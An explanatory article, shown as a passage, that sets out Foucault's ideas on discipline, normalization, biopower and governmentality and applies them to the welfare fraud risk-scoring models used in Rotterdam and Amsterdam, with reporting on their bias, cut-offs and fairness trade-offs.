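# Algorithmic Governmentality: Foucault's Theory of Power and the Automated Classification of People

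## What did Foucault mean by discipline, normalization and biopower?

Algorithmic governmentality is a term from legal and political theory for governing people by collecting data about them, mining the data for patterns and acting on the resulting profiles. The legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns use it for systems that, in their view, never address people as subjects, meaning people who have reasons and can speak for themselves. The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) introduced the word "governmentality" in a 1978 lecture. Since about 1990, theorists have applied and revised his account of power to explain databases, profiles and risk scores.

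Foucault argued that power in modern Western societies works less by forbidding things than by observing, comparing and sorting people, and that no one needs to direct the whole system. He developed this argument over roughly a decade, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), and in lectures, essays and interviews up to his death. His vocabulary changed during that time. He used "normalization" in particular more loosely in 1975 than in 1978, and readers who miss the change tend to get confused.

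Foucault was also reluctant to call his work a theory. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault (1982) says that his ideas are neither a theory nor a methodology, and that his aim is a history of the ways Western culture turns human beings into subjects. In his 1978 lecture course, *Security, Territory, Population*, he had declined to call his work history and preferred "philosophy", by which he meant the politics of truth. The two statements are somewhat at odds, although his material, such as school rules, drill regulations, building plans and mortality tables, is historical by any ordinary standard. Neither text offers a general theory of power from which someone could derive and test predictions.

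### Discipline and its three instruments

Discipline is Foucault's name for a kind of power that trains people as individuals. In *The means of correct training*, a chapter of the English translation of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault (1977) attributes its success to three simple instruments: hierarchical observation, in which supervisors watch people; normalizing judgement, which measures them against a norm; and the examination. Much of his evidence comes from French schools of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including the École Militaire, which trained army officers, and the Christian Schools, which taught poor children.

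Hierarchical observation starts with the design of the building. At the École Militaire, pupils slept in small rooms along a corridor, with officers' quarters spaced so that every ten pupils had an officer on each side. Each room was to have a window onto the corridor, from chest height nearly to the ceiling. In the dining room, the inspectors of studies sat on a raised platform from which they could see all the tables of their divisions. The latrines had half-doors, so that the supervisor on duty could see a pupil's head and legs, and side walls high enough to stop the pupils seeing one another.

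The observation is hierarchical because it passes through intermediaries. One teacher cannot watch a large class, so Batencour, who wrote on parish schools, picked officers from among the best pupils. "Observers" noted who left the bench, who chattered and who had come without a rosary, and "intendants" supervised the observers. Everyone who supervises is also supervised. Foucault concludes that although this pyramid of supervision has a head, the power comes from the arrangement as a whole, and no one in it owns that power.

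Normalizing judgement punishes people for falling short of a standard, whereas a court punishes acts that a law forbids. Schools, workshops and barracks punished things the law ignored, such as lateness, inattention or an untidy body. The Prussian infantry regulations demanded the "greatest severity" towards a soldier who had not learnt to handle his rifle correctly, which made inability itself an offence. The penalty was usually more training. For example, a pupil who had forgotten yesterday's catechism had to learn it without a mistake and repeat it the next day. Rewards mattered as much as penalties. The Christian Schools ran a points system in which a child who owed an imposition worth six points could hand over a privilege worth ten and receive four back. Because the teacher kept a running balance for every child, the system ranked the children as well as their acts.

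The École Militaire used epaulettes to show how it ranked its pupils. The "very good" wore silver and had the right to purely military punishments. The "good" wore red silk and silver, the "médiocres" red wool, and the "bad" brown wool. The "bad" were liable to every punishment, including solitary confinement in a dark dungeon. For a time there was also a "shameful" class, dressed in sackcloth and kept apart. Pupils moved up or down according to reports from officers and teachers, and the school intended the shameful class to disappear as its members reformed. In Foucault's account, arrangements like this perform five operations: they compare people, differentiate them, rank them, press them towards the same model and mark the limit beyond which someone counts as abnormal. He adds that the rule applied may be a minimum, an average or an optimum. He was more precise about this three years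 later.

The examination combines watching people with judging them. The Christian Schools wanted to test pupils every day of the week, on spelling one day, arithmetic the next, then catechism and handwriting, with a monthly examination to choose candidates for the inspector. The École des Ponts et Chaussées, which trained engineers, held sixteen examinations a year. Foucault attributes three effects to the practice. First, it exposes the people under authority rather than those who hold it. A king displayed himself while his subjects remained in the background, but a pupil under examination is in full view and the authority behind the examination hardly appears. Second, it leaves a file on each person, and once everyone has one, administrators can compare the files, calculate averages and set norms. Third, it makes each person a "case", an individual whom a teacher or doctor can describe,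 measure against others and then correct, classify or exclude.

Regular examination also taught the examiners. It gave teachers the material for a science of teaching, and hospitals changed in a similar way. In 1661 the physician of the Hôtel-Dieu, the great Paris hospital, had to make one visit a day. By 1771 the hospital had a resident physician, and its patients were under almost continual observation. This is why Foucault insists that power produces things, and that "excludes", "represses" and "censors" are the wrong verbs for it. For him, the individual with a measured aptitude and a record is one of the things power produces.

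Most of the evidence in the chapter consists of regulations and plans. These show in great detail what founders and administrators wanted from pupils and soldiers, but they are much weaker evidence of what the pupils and soldiers did.

### The Panopticon

The best-known image in *Discipline and Punish* is the Panopticon, a building that Foucault treats as a diagram in the next chapter, *Panopticism* (Foucault, 1995, a later printing). The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed it in the late eighteenth century as an inspection house, mainly for prisoners. A ring of cells surrounds a central tower. Each cell runs the full depth of the ring, with one window facing the tower and another facing outside, so daylight from behind shows the inmate's outline to anyone in the tower. Solid side walls cut the inmates off from one another. Bentham put blinds on the tower's windows and added partitions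 and zigzag passages inside, so that no shadow, noise or light would reveal whether an inspector was there.

Prisoners who could see the inspector would know when they had to behave. Because they can't, they have to assume that someone may always be looking, which gives them a reason to behave even when the tower is empty. The surveillance is therefore "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". Bentham's principle was that power should be visible and unverifiable: inmates always see the tower but never know whether anyone is watching from it. Constant inspection is unnecessary, and it would not be enough on its own, because inmates must also know that they may be watched. A prisoner who had never been told what the tower was for would have no reason to act differently, however closely the inspector watched.

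It hardly matters who is watching as long as the inmates believe that someone is. In the director's absence, his family, friends, visitors or servants could take his place, whether out of duty or idle curiosity. Foucault says that the machine "automatizes and disindividualizes" power, an idea he soon extended by claiming that power has aims but no subject who chose them. The director is also under observation, since an inspector who arrives unannounced can judge the whole establishment at a glance, and Bentham wanted the public to have the same right.

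Foucault describes the Panopticon as a mechanism in its ideal form, without obstacles, resistance or friction. He thought its principle had spread from prisons to schools, hospitals and workshops, and he cites many institutions that used some form of close supervision. But he infers from the Panopticon's design that inmates come to police themselves. Only empirical evidence can show whether people under real surveillance do so, and for how long.

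### Biopower

Discipline works on individual bodies. In *Right of Death and Power over Life*, the closing part of his 1976 volume on sexuality, Foucault places it within a larger change. The old sovereign held power over life only through the right to kill or refrain from killing, to "take life or let live". The rest of his power also consisted largely of taking, in the form of a share of his subjects' goods, labour and blood. Foucault argues that from the seventeenth century onwards, Western rulers and institutions began to exercise a different kind of power, which he calls biopower. It aimed to make life grow, organize it and increase its usefulness.

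Biopower, as Foucault describes it, has two poles. The first, discipline, treats the individual body as a machine to train and make both useful and docile. The second, which formed somewhat later, is the biopolitics of the population. It concerns what he calls the species body: births and deaths, the level of health, the length of life, and the conditions that make these vary, such as housing and migration. The two poles were still fairly separate in the eighteenth century and came together in the nineteenth. On this view, sex became a political issue because it belonged to both, since it involved individual conduct and also affected the birth rate.

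Foucault points out that wars became bloodier after 1800, even as power came to focus on life, and that states now fought them in the name of a whole population's survival. Lemke, in *The Government of Living Beings*, describes the repressive power over death as continuing, but subordinate to a power that deals with living beings and no longer simply with legal subjects. This change also affected law. Older law sets limits and threatens whoever crosses them, whereas officials who manage health or productivity need to measure and correct people continuously, and they arrange people around a norm. Foucault thought that the courts remained but were becoming one regulatory body among others, and that law itself was operating more and more as a norm.

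Erlenbusch-Anderson (2020), in *The Beginning of a Study of Biopower*, notes that Foucault sometimes uses "biopower" and "biopolitics" interchangeably and sometimes treats biopolitics as one form of biopower, with discipline as the other. The second usage is clearer, and only the second fits the two poles he described in 1976.

### Law, discipline and security

In the 1978 lectures, Foucault takes up the population pole, beginning with an example about theft that he calls childish. The legal mechanism is a law against theft with a penalty attached, which divides the permitted from the forbidden. Discipline keeps the law but adds supervision that might pick out a thief before the theft, and a prison regime meant to reform the thief afterwards. Foucault calls the third mechanism security. It keeps all of this, but those who govern now also ask what the average rate of theft is, which towns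 and social groups it occurs in, and how the cost of theft compares with the cost of suppressing it. They ask whether it would be better to tolerate a little more theft or a little more repression. Their aim is to hold theft within an acceptable range rather than to abolish it.

He then tells the same story through three diseases. Medieval authorities dealt with leprosy by exclusion, using laws and religious rituals to divide the population into lepers and everyone else. Towns used a grid against the plague. Under the late seventeenth-century order that opens *Panopticism*, officials closed the town and confined the residents to their houses. A syndic, the official in charge of a street, locked each door from the outside. Every day he called the residents by name to their windows, asked after anyone who failed to appear, and sent reports up towards the mayor. Each person had a place, a name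 and an entry in the register. Foucault saw the plague town as the dream of a perfectly disciplined society, though one that lasted only as long as the emergency.

Smallpox led to a different response. Inoculation arrived in Western Europe around 1720 and vaccination around 1800. Inoculation gave people a mild case under controlled conditions to protect them from a severe one. Nobody could explain in medical terms at the time why it worked, and it won acceptance partly through calculations of risk. According to figures Foucault quotes, a newborn had a two in three chance of catching smallpox, and the disease killed about one person in eight. Doctors and administrators could compare those odds with the risk of dying from inoculation, and could calculate them separately for each age, town and occupation.

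The editors' notes to the lectures contain a blunt example of this reasoning. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that general inoculation would save society several thousand people. He thought it preferable even if it killed some infants, since smallpox also killed adults who had become useful. The mathematician d'Alembert reacted with hostility. Bernoulli himself said his conclusion held if one set aside the point of view of the individual, which fairly describes what changes when the population becomes what officials manage.

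*Security, Territory, Population*, Protevi's outline of Foucault's course, summarizes the three mechanisms. Law states what people must not do and leaves the rest open. Discipline prescribes what they must do and forbids the rest. Under security, those who govern let things happen at one level to get good effects at the level of the population. Foucault's other main example was the policy of the physiocrats, the eighteenth-century French economists who wanted free trade in grain. Earlier governments had tried to prevent scarcity by regulating the market, whereas the physiocrats relied on the market's own swings to cancel it out.

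Foucault explicitly denied that law, discipline and security followed one another as separate ages. The old penal code punished a servant's petty theft with death because such thefts were likely, which was already a calculation of the security type. Prison reformers made another when they tried to correct inmates according to their risk of relapse. The security measures of Foucault's own day, in turn, had brought a great mass of new legislation and more surveillance and diagnosis of individuals. Over time, the dominant mechanism changes, and so does the way it uses the others. He had said much the same in 1975, when he wrote that discipline had infiltrated other forms of power without replacing them.

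Foucault later revised his view of how modern the Panopticon was. By 1978 he was calling it modern in one sense but "completely archaic" in another, because it lets a central observer see everyone, and even the oldest sovereigns wanted no subject to escape their notice. By contrast, an official who manages smallpox by its rates does not need to watch everyone.

### Normation and normalization

The most technical distinction in the lectures concerns where a norm comes from. In discipline, the norm comes first. Someone decides on the best way to hold a rifle or form a letter, trains people to do it that way, and then separates those who can from those who cannot. A person is "normal" if they can match the model. Because the model is set in advance, Foucault proposed calling this procedure "normation".

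In security, officials work in the reverse order. They first measure how a disease is distributed across the whole population and within each age group, region and occupation. Each resulting curve is "normal" in the sense that it shows what one would expect for that group. They then compare the curves. Children under three caught smallpox more easily and died of it more often than other people, so the aim of preventive medicine was to bring their rate down towards the general one. Officials derive the norm from the observed distributions, and this is normalization in the strict sense.

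Such a norm moves with the population from which it is derived, partly as a result of the measures taken to meet it. In an invented example, a disease kills 200 of 1,000 small children and 50 of 1,000 older people. The overall rate is 125 per thousand, and this becomes the target for the children. If a campaign reduces the children's deaths to 125, the overall rate falls to 87.5 per thousand, and the children are above the average again. Foucault remarks that the average will itself change as the groups change. A drill sergeant's model of the correct grip, by contrast, stays the same until someone rewrites the manual.

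A distribution alone does not establish which part of it people should imitate. Foucault writes that some curves serve as the norm because they are more normal than the others, "or at any rate more favorable", and with the second phrase he concedes that somebody has judged what is favourable. No one will dispute that judgement about smallpox deaths, but people may well dispute it about school results or arrest rates, and then the claim that the norm simply came out of the data hides a choice. The line between the two procedures is also less clear in practice than in the lecture. The disciplinary rule Foucault described in 1975 could already be an average, and the keepers of eighteenth-century hospital registers could already use them to determine averages and fix norms. The distinction is best applied to particular decisions, by asking whether a given standard existed before the measurements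 or came out of them.

The meaning of "case" changes along with the norm. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) treats a case as an individual with a file. In the smallpox lecture, a case is one occurrence in a distribution. This introduces the notions of risk, which can be calculated for each person from age, place and occupation, and danger, which is whatever raises that risk. In this sense, it was dangerous to be under three and more dangerous to live in a town than in the country, and one could say so without examining any particular child.

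### Governmentality

In *Governmentality*, his lecture of 1 February 1978, Foucault said that he had given his course the wrong title and would really like to undertake a history of "governmentality". He had been reading sixteenth-century manuals on the art of governing, including one by Guillaume de La Perrière, and found in them an idea of rule that differed from sovereignty. The aim of sovereignty is circular, because the good it seeks is obedience to the sovereign's law. To govern, in La Perrière's sense, is to arrange people and things so that each reaches a suitable end, such as more wealth, enough to eat or a growing population. Government does this through tactics, and laws are only one kind. Some of these tactics work without people being fully aware of them, as when an administration encourages births or steers migration towards certain regions.

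Foucault uses the word "governmentality" in three senses in the lecture. The first is the whole set of institutions, procedures, calculations and tactics that target the population, with political economy as their main form of knowledge and security as their technical means. The other two, as Protevi lists them, are the long tendency in the West for government in this sense to gain precedence over sovereignty and discipline, and the process by which the state became "governmentalized". Foucault again describes sovereignty, discipline and government as a triangle, rather than as a succession in which one type of society replaces another. He adds that discipline was never more important than when it became necessary to manage a population, because that means managing its details as well as its totals.

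Later writers mostly use "governmentality" more broadly, for the ways of thinking and the techniques that a state, a school, a firm or anyone else uses to direct how people behave. Foucault's 1982 essay supports this use. It recovers an old meaning of "government" that covered the direction of children, souls, families and the sick, and it defines governing as "to structure the possible field of action of others". Foucault also traced the modern state's care for each individual back to the Christian pastor. Erlenbusch-Anderson observes that most readers of the 1978 lectures now take them to be about governmentality, although Foucault opened them as a study of biopower.

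### Power and domination

The same essay contains Foucault's most careful account of power, which he defines as a way of acting on other people's present or possible actions. Violence acts directly on a body by forcing, bending or breaking it. Someone who exercises power makes certain actions easier or harder, more attractive or less so, but the other person still acts. Power therefore exists only over people who are free, in the modest sense that they can act in several ways. Foucault gives the example of a slave in chains, who in his view is under physical constraint and not in a power relation. Bentham's prisoner is subject to both constraint and power. The cell walls constrain him physically, but he still chooses how to behave inside them, and the tower influences that choice.

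Foucault accepts that power, defined this widely, is everywhere. He writes that a society without power relations "can only be an abstraction", but he denies that this makes any particular relation necessary. People under power could always act otherwise, so they always have some possibility of refusing. Calling an arrangement a form of power, in this sense, does not by itself criticize it, because parents, teachers and doctors all act on the actions of others, often to those people's benefit.

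Foucault called the objectionable cases "domination". At the end of the essay, he describes it as a general structure of power that long confrontation has consolidated and that people more or less take for granted. He returned to the relation between ethics and freedom in a January 1984 interview, *The ethic of care for the self as a practice of freedom* (Foucault, 1987). In his late interviews, "domination" means power relations so fixed that the people subject to them can hardly change them. A tenant who can complain, withhold the rent, organize the neighbours or move out is in a power relation with the landlord. If one landlord owns every house within reach and the courts always take his side, the tenant can still grumble and pay late, but nothing the tenant does changes the terms. The difference between the two cases is one of degree, and Foucault gave no way to measure it.

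Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, argues that Foucault's late distinction obscures a further one, between states of domination and effects of domination. An effect of domination occurs when people accept existing power relations as inevitable and fixed. This could seemingly happen even where the relations are still open to change, e.g. to a tenant who has never thought of asking the neighbours. Freyenhagen holds that theory can do the most for people's freedom in such cases, and that Foucault wrote in a way meant to address them.

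## How does a scoring system sort people, and where do its norms come from?

A welfare office can rarely investigate everyone it pays. It can choose people at random, follow up tips from neighbours, or rank everyone by a risk score and investigate the highest scores first. These scores usually come from supervised learning. A computer fits a formula to past cases whose outcomes people have recorded, then applies the formula to new cases.

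To build and use a scoring system, somebody has to choose the outcome to predict, label past cases, select the variables, fit the model, score current clients, set a cut-off and decide what happens to the people above it. A standard for who counts as suspicious can enter at any of these steps. The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and from 2017 to 2021 it ranked them with a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, examines the last version for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the team the model and its code but refused to share the training data, which it then disclosed by accident, without the labels, in the source code of a web page of charts.

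### From a rule to a score

Rotterdam chose to predict an outcome broader than fraud. Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances and living situation, and the city wanted to find those who had not. According to ministerial answers to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the city said that its model did not detect fraud but estimated the chance of a problem with the lawfulness of a benefit. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a *WIRED* article republished by the Pulitzer Center, points out that the training labels put honest mistakes on a form in the same category as organized crime. The city said that many violations arose from a reporting procedure that many recipients did not understand. A model fitted to such labels cannot separate people likely to misread a form from people likely to cheat.

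The labels came from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each marked "yes" or "no" according to what the investigators found. About half were marked "yes", but when the city picked recipients at random, it found some illegality in only about 21 per cent. The training set included random checks, but also people investigated because of anonymous tips or in themed checks on, for example, all the men in one postcode. Braun and colleagues explain how this can mislead a model even if no investigator is prejudiced. Suppose tips uncover more violations than themed checks do, and more of the tips concern women. The fitted model will then associate women with illegality, even if men and women break the rules equally often.

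Rotterdam's training data included only 52 recipients under 27, while a proportionate sample would have included about 880. With so few examples, the scores for the youngest recipients were close to guesswork. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable, and the younger the recipient, the higher the score.

Rotterdam's fraud score used 315 variables, ranging from the banal, like the number of emails a person had sent to the city, to the intimate, like the length of their last relationship. Fifty-four were caseworkers' own judgements, including remarks on appearance and an assessment of how well someone could persuade others. One field held general comments, which the software converted to 1 if the caseworker had written anything and to 0 if not. A note that a man showed no desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a note that he did. The caseworkers' manual didn't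 mention that their notes would go into the score.

The list left out race, ethnicity and place of birth, but about 20 variables concerned language, which in Rotterdam predicts migrant background fairly well. One variable coded native language as a number. Half the people in the data had a 0, and the city did not know what the 0 meant.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) traces many of the categories through the history of Dutch welfare policy, in which officials had long judged mothers by how closely their households matched a family with a male breadwinner. From the 1970s onwards, reforms tied benefits more closely to efforts to find work, and publicly funded research linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. The chapter argues that a review of the categories could have exposed the bias before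 the city used the model. This history helps to explain why a welfare office would hold data on former partners and household composition, but it explains less about the weight each variable received, which depended on how the model was fitted to the labels.

Rotterdam fitted the model with a method called gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer leads to a number. Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions each. The software built 500 trees in sequence, each meant to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and combined their numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Since men and women can go down different branches, the same trait may raise one person's score and lower another's. Mothers with debts could come under more suspicion without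 anyone at the city writing a rule to that effect or believing they deserved it.

The city's internal evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since the model did beat chance, but it is a weak basis for sending investigators to people's homes.

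### The cut-off

Rotterdam's code classified the highest-scoring tenth of recipients as high risk, which would be about 3,000 people. In practice, the city worked down the ranking, typically investigating 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, and did not always investigate the same person two years running. Whether a score led to an investigation depended on how many people ranked higher and how many investigations the city carried out, so no particular score was suspicious in itself.

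In a hypothetical city, 200 of 10,000 recipients commit fraud, and a model ranks all 10,000 by risk. If investigators take the top 1,000, they catch 100 of the fraudsters and also investigate 900 innocent people. A random 1,000 would contain about 20 fraudsters, so the model is five times as good as chance and far better than Rotterdam's. Most of the people it flags are still innocent, mainly because fraud is rare. Even with a good ranking, most of the top 1,000 must come from the 9,800 honest recipients.

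Now the city cuts its budget, and investigators take only the top 500. They catch 70 fraudsters and investigate 430 innocent people. The share of correct flags rises from 10 to 14 per cent, but 130 of the 200 fraudsters escape instead of 100. The 500 people between the two cut-offs, 30 of them fraudsters and 470 innocent, were high risk under the old budget and are not under the new one. A woman ranked 700th is no longer high risk, although her behaviour, file and score have not changed.

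Other people's scores can also change her rank. Suppose a man is ranked 505th when the cut-off is 500. Ten people above him find jobs and leave the welfare rolls, so he moves up to 495th and investigators call him in. A percentile cut-off also produces the same number of suspects whatever people do. If fraud fell from 200 cases to 20, investigators would still call in the top 500.

The same thing happened to the composite recipients that the reporters constructed for Rotterdam. They began with a typical 30-year-old man born in the city, at position 16,815 on a list of 30,000 where everyone above 27,000 risked investigation, and changed his data step by step. Changing his sex to female moved the person up 4,542 places, and adding two children moved her up another 2,134. Being single after a long relationship added 3,267, which left her 242 places short of the line, and trouble paying bills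 put her over it. All of these changes were to her circumstances, and none was an act of fraud. The reporters did not have the real list, so they estimated the positions from 30,000 simulated scores with the average and spread that the city had given them.

### Who ended up near the top

Braun and colleagues tested for such effects across the whole dataset. They compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and non-parents. They also made copies of the data that changed only one trait, for instance one copy in which all 12,707 people were women and another in which all were men, and ran both through the model. Comparing the copies separates the effect of the trait from the effects of everything that tends to go with it.

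When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.22 times as likely to land in the high-risk group as when they set it to good. Women were 1.25 times as likely to land there as men. Parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data, mostly because of other variables. When the reporters changed only parenthood, having one child made people just 1.09 times as likely to be in the group. The traits' effects also compounded. A copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk cases as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

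These tests show how the model treated each trait, but not whether the groups it ranked high broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the labels. Some of the altered records also describe unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, although the reporters got mostly similar results from a synthetic dataset. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed its selection of variables four times without eliminating the problem.

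The consequences for the people selected ranged from a request for bank statements to a home visit. Investigators went through one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. Small errors led to cuts in benefits and large demands for repayment.

The Municipality of Rotterdam told its council that it had last used the model in 2021 and had since paused work on a successor. This contradicts some later accounts, which say that the city dropped the model after the press coverage of 2023. The city's executive also accepted all the recommendations in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, on the ethical use of algorithms.

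### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the scandal over false fraud accusations against parents claiming Dutch childcare benefits became public. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. Its designers avoided many of Rotterdam's choices. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model had 15 variables, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background. People can trace the model's output back to each variable. The designers also left out age and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (*MIT Technology Review*, republished by the Pulitzer Center, 2025).

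The labels had the same weakness as Rotterdam's. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice.

The city then had to decide what fairness meant. Figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the first version of the model show how much that decision mattered.

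| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

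The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no realistic model can treat them equally by all these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations do harm and that the groups should bear this harm equally. The choice is defensible, but the city could not have derived it from the data.

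The city's first model had wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. To meet its standard, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and among the remaining cases it did the reverse. The reweighted model wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates, but full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than they had before.

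The city had sought advice from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that so much data processing was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response but went ahead. In a 2023 pilot, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

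According to the reporters, the pilot failed on both counts. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model fitted to data in which half the cases were suspicious. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

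The Municipality of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on performance. The reporters' accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which a fair comparison would require. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city had calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. "Inconclusive" may be a reasonable description of the bias analysis, since 1,600 applications leave only small groups when divided by nationality and outcome.

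Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because, according to both accounts, the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, whose mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's earlier analysis.

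### Which of Foucault's norms is at work?

The duty to report a second income or a new flatmate existed before anyone collected data on people who fail to report them. An investigator compares each recipient with that fixed rule and separates those who comply from those who do not, which is what Foucault calls normation. The match is complicated a little by the fact that the rule is also a law, because Foucault said in his 1978 lectures that he was looking for techniques that develop below a system of law, "in its margins and maybe even against it". Scoring fits that description well. Dutch law does not forbid being 28, having two children or falling behind with the bills, but in Rotterdam all of these made a home visit more likely.

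A percentile cut-off is normalization in the strict sense, because the score that counts as high depends on everyone's scores and changes with the population. But part of the norm is fixed beforehand, when someone decides that the share will be a tenth or that there is money for 1,000 investigations. The purpose also differs from that of the doctors who hoped to bring the worst smallpox death rates into line. A percentile cut-off can't do that for scores, because a tenth of the population will always be in the top tenth. Amsterdam used a fixed threshold of 0.56 instead, so an applicant's status did not depend on who else had applied. However, the number of people flagged had no set limit, and in the pilot it rose too high.

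The hand-labelled training set connects the two kinds of norm. Each label is a verdict on one person under the fixed rule. The fitting procedure finds a statistical pattern in thousands of these verdicts, and a current recipient's score measures how closely they resemble the people whom investigators caught. The statistical norm therefore reflects the fixed rule, as well as the habits of the neighbours who phoned in tips and the officials who chose which postcodes to check. Amsterdam's reweighting added another standard fixed in advance. The city applied normation to a model, rather than to a soldier or a pupil, when it decided what a fair distribution of errors would be and then adjusted the data until the model conformed to it.

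The notions of case, risk and danger from the smallpox lecture fit Rotterdam closely. Each recipient was a case in a distribution, with a calculated risk, and being young was "dangerous" in the same statistical sense as being under three in a smallpox epidemic. But in the lecture the calculation exists to protect the small child, who is in danger, whereas Rotterdam treated the recipient as the danger. Debt or a recent separation, which might have been a reason to offer help, counted in favour of investigating them.

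Older disciplinary techniques supplied much of the data for Rotterdam's model. The 54 variables drawn from caseworkers' judgements came from interviews and files, much as a pupil's rank came from the examination. But unlike the schools, the model did not train anyone. It set no exercises, and recipients had no test to retake and no example of good conduct to follow, since most of what raised their scores was not conduct.

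Often people did not know about the examination either. External auditors found that residents had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to another article on the Pulitzer Center site. Bentham intended his tower to make people police themselves, but a score can't have that effect on people who don't know about it. Discipline in the full sense returned only when an official investigated, by summoning the person, asking for bank statements or coming to the door. In Amsterdam, employees also reviewed flagged applications before the final decision. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, lists one employee to check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another to investigate it, and a third, from a different department, to decide.

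### Sorting without labels

The models described so far are supervised, and their labels carry an earlier norm into the score. In clustering, the analyst supplies records without any recorded outcome, and the software groups similar ones together. Given the same 10,000 invented recipients, a clustering program might return five groups, one made up mostly of people who have moved house often and who contact the city by email. Nothing in the output marks that group as suspicious, so clustering is a better example than Rotterdam's model for theorists who claim that data mining has no norms.

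People still make choices here, but at other points. The analyst selects the variables, decides how to measure resemblance and often sets the number of groups, and a different choice can put the same person in a different group. The groups also have no practical effect until an official decides what to do with them. If the city sends investigators to the people who move house often, it has judged frequent moves suspicious without any past case of fraud to support that judgement. It could equally use the same list to help them find stable homes.

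## How did theorists extend Foucault from prisons to databases?

Foucault died in 1984, when banks, police forces and tax offices already kept computer files on large numbers of people. The sociologist David Lyon remarked in *The Electronic Eye* (1994) that Foucault seems never to have commented on what computers did for administrative power. Other writers took up the question and disagreed about how much of his account to keep. Some thought the database had perfected the Panopticon, and others that it had made the prison a poor model of how power worked.

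An invented loan application helps show what each theorist would notice. Maria, a self-employed electrician, applies online to a bank for €8,000 to replace her van. She enters her income, address and years in business. The bank's software adds her credit record and a file from a data broker, and the bank refuses her within a minute. Forty years earlier, a manager would probably have met her in person, looked over her accounts and formed an opinion of her.

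### Risk factors in place of a person

The French sociologist Robert Castel (1991), in *From dangerousness to risk*, described a similar change in psychiatry and social work. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists tried to prevent violence by identifying dangerous individuals. Castel found the idea of dangerousness paradoxical because it was supposed to be a quality inside the patient, yet only a later act could prove it. The idea also encouraged confinement, because nobody could show that a man in an asylum would have stayed harmless outside, but everyone would hear about it if a psychiatrist left a killer free. However, psychiatrists could diagnose only one patient at a time, and asylums were expensive. The number of people confined in France levelled off at around 100,000.

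For Castel, a risk comes from a combination of abstract factors that make some unwanted behaviour more or less probable, not from anything within a particular person. His main example is GAMIN, a system that France began to install in 1976 to detect childhood abnormalities. Every infant was to have three examinations, at a few days, a few months and two years. The records combined the mother's illnesses with social facts, such as whether she was unmarried, under age or foreign. If enough factors coincided, the system automatically issued an alert, and a social worker or other specialist visited the family to check for real danger. A family could therefore come under suspicion because of a combination of factors, before anyone had noticed a problem in the home.

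Castel concluded that surveillance no longer required contact between the watcher and the watched, whereas the Panopticon had needed both to be physically present. He went further, writing that "there is no longer a subject", only factors and correlations. GAMIN doesn't quite support this, since the alert led to a visit to one particular family. Officials could now suspect a mother without meeting her, but they could do little about it until they did.

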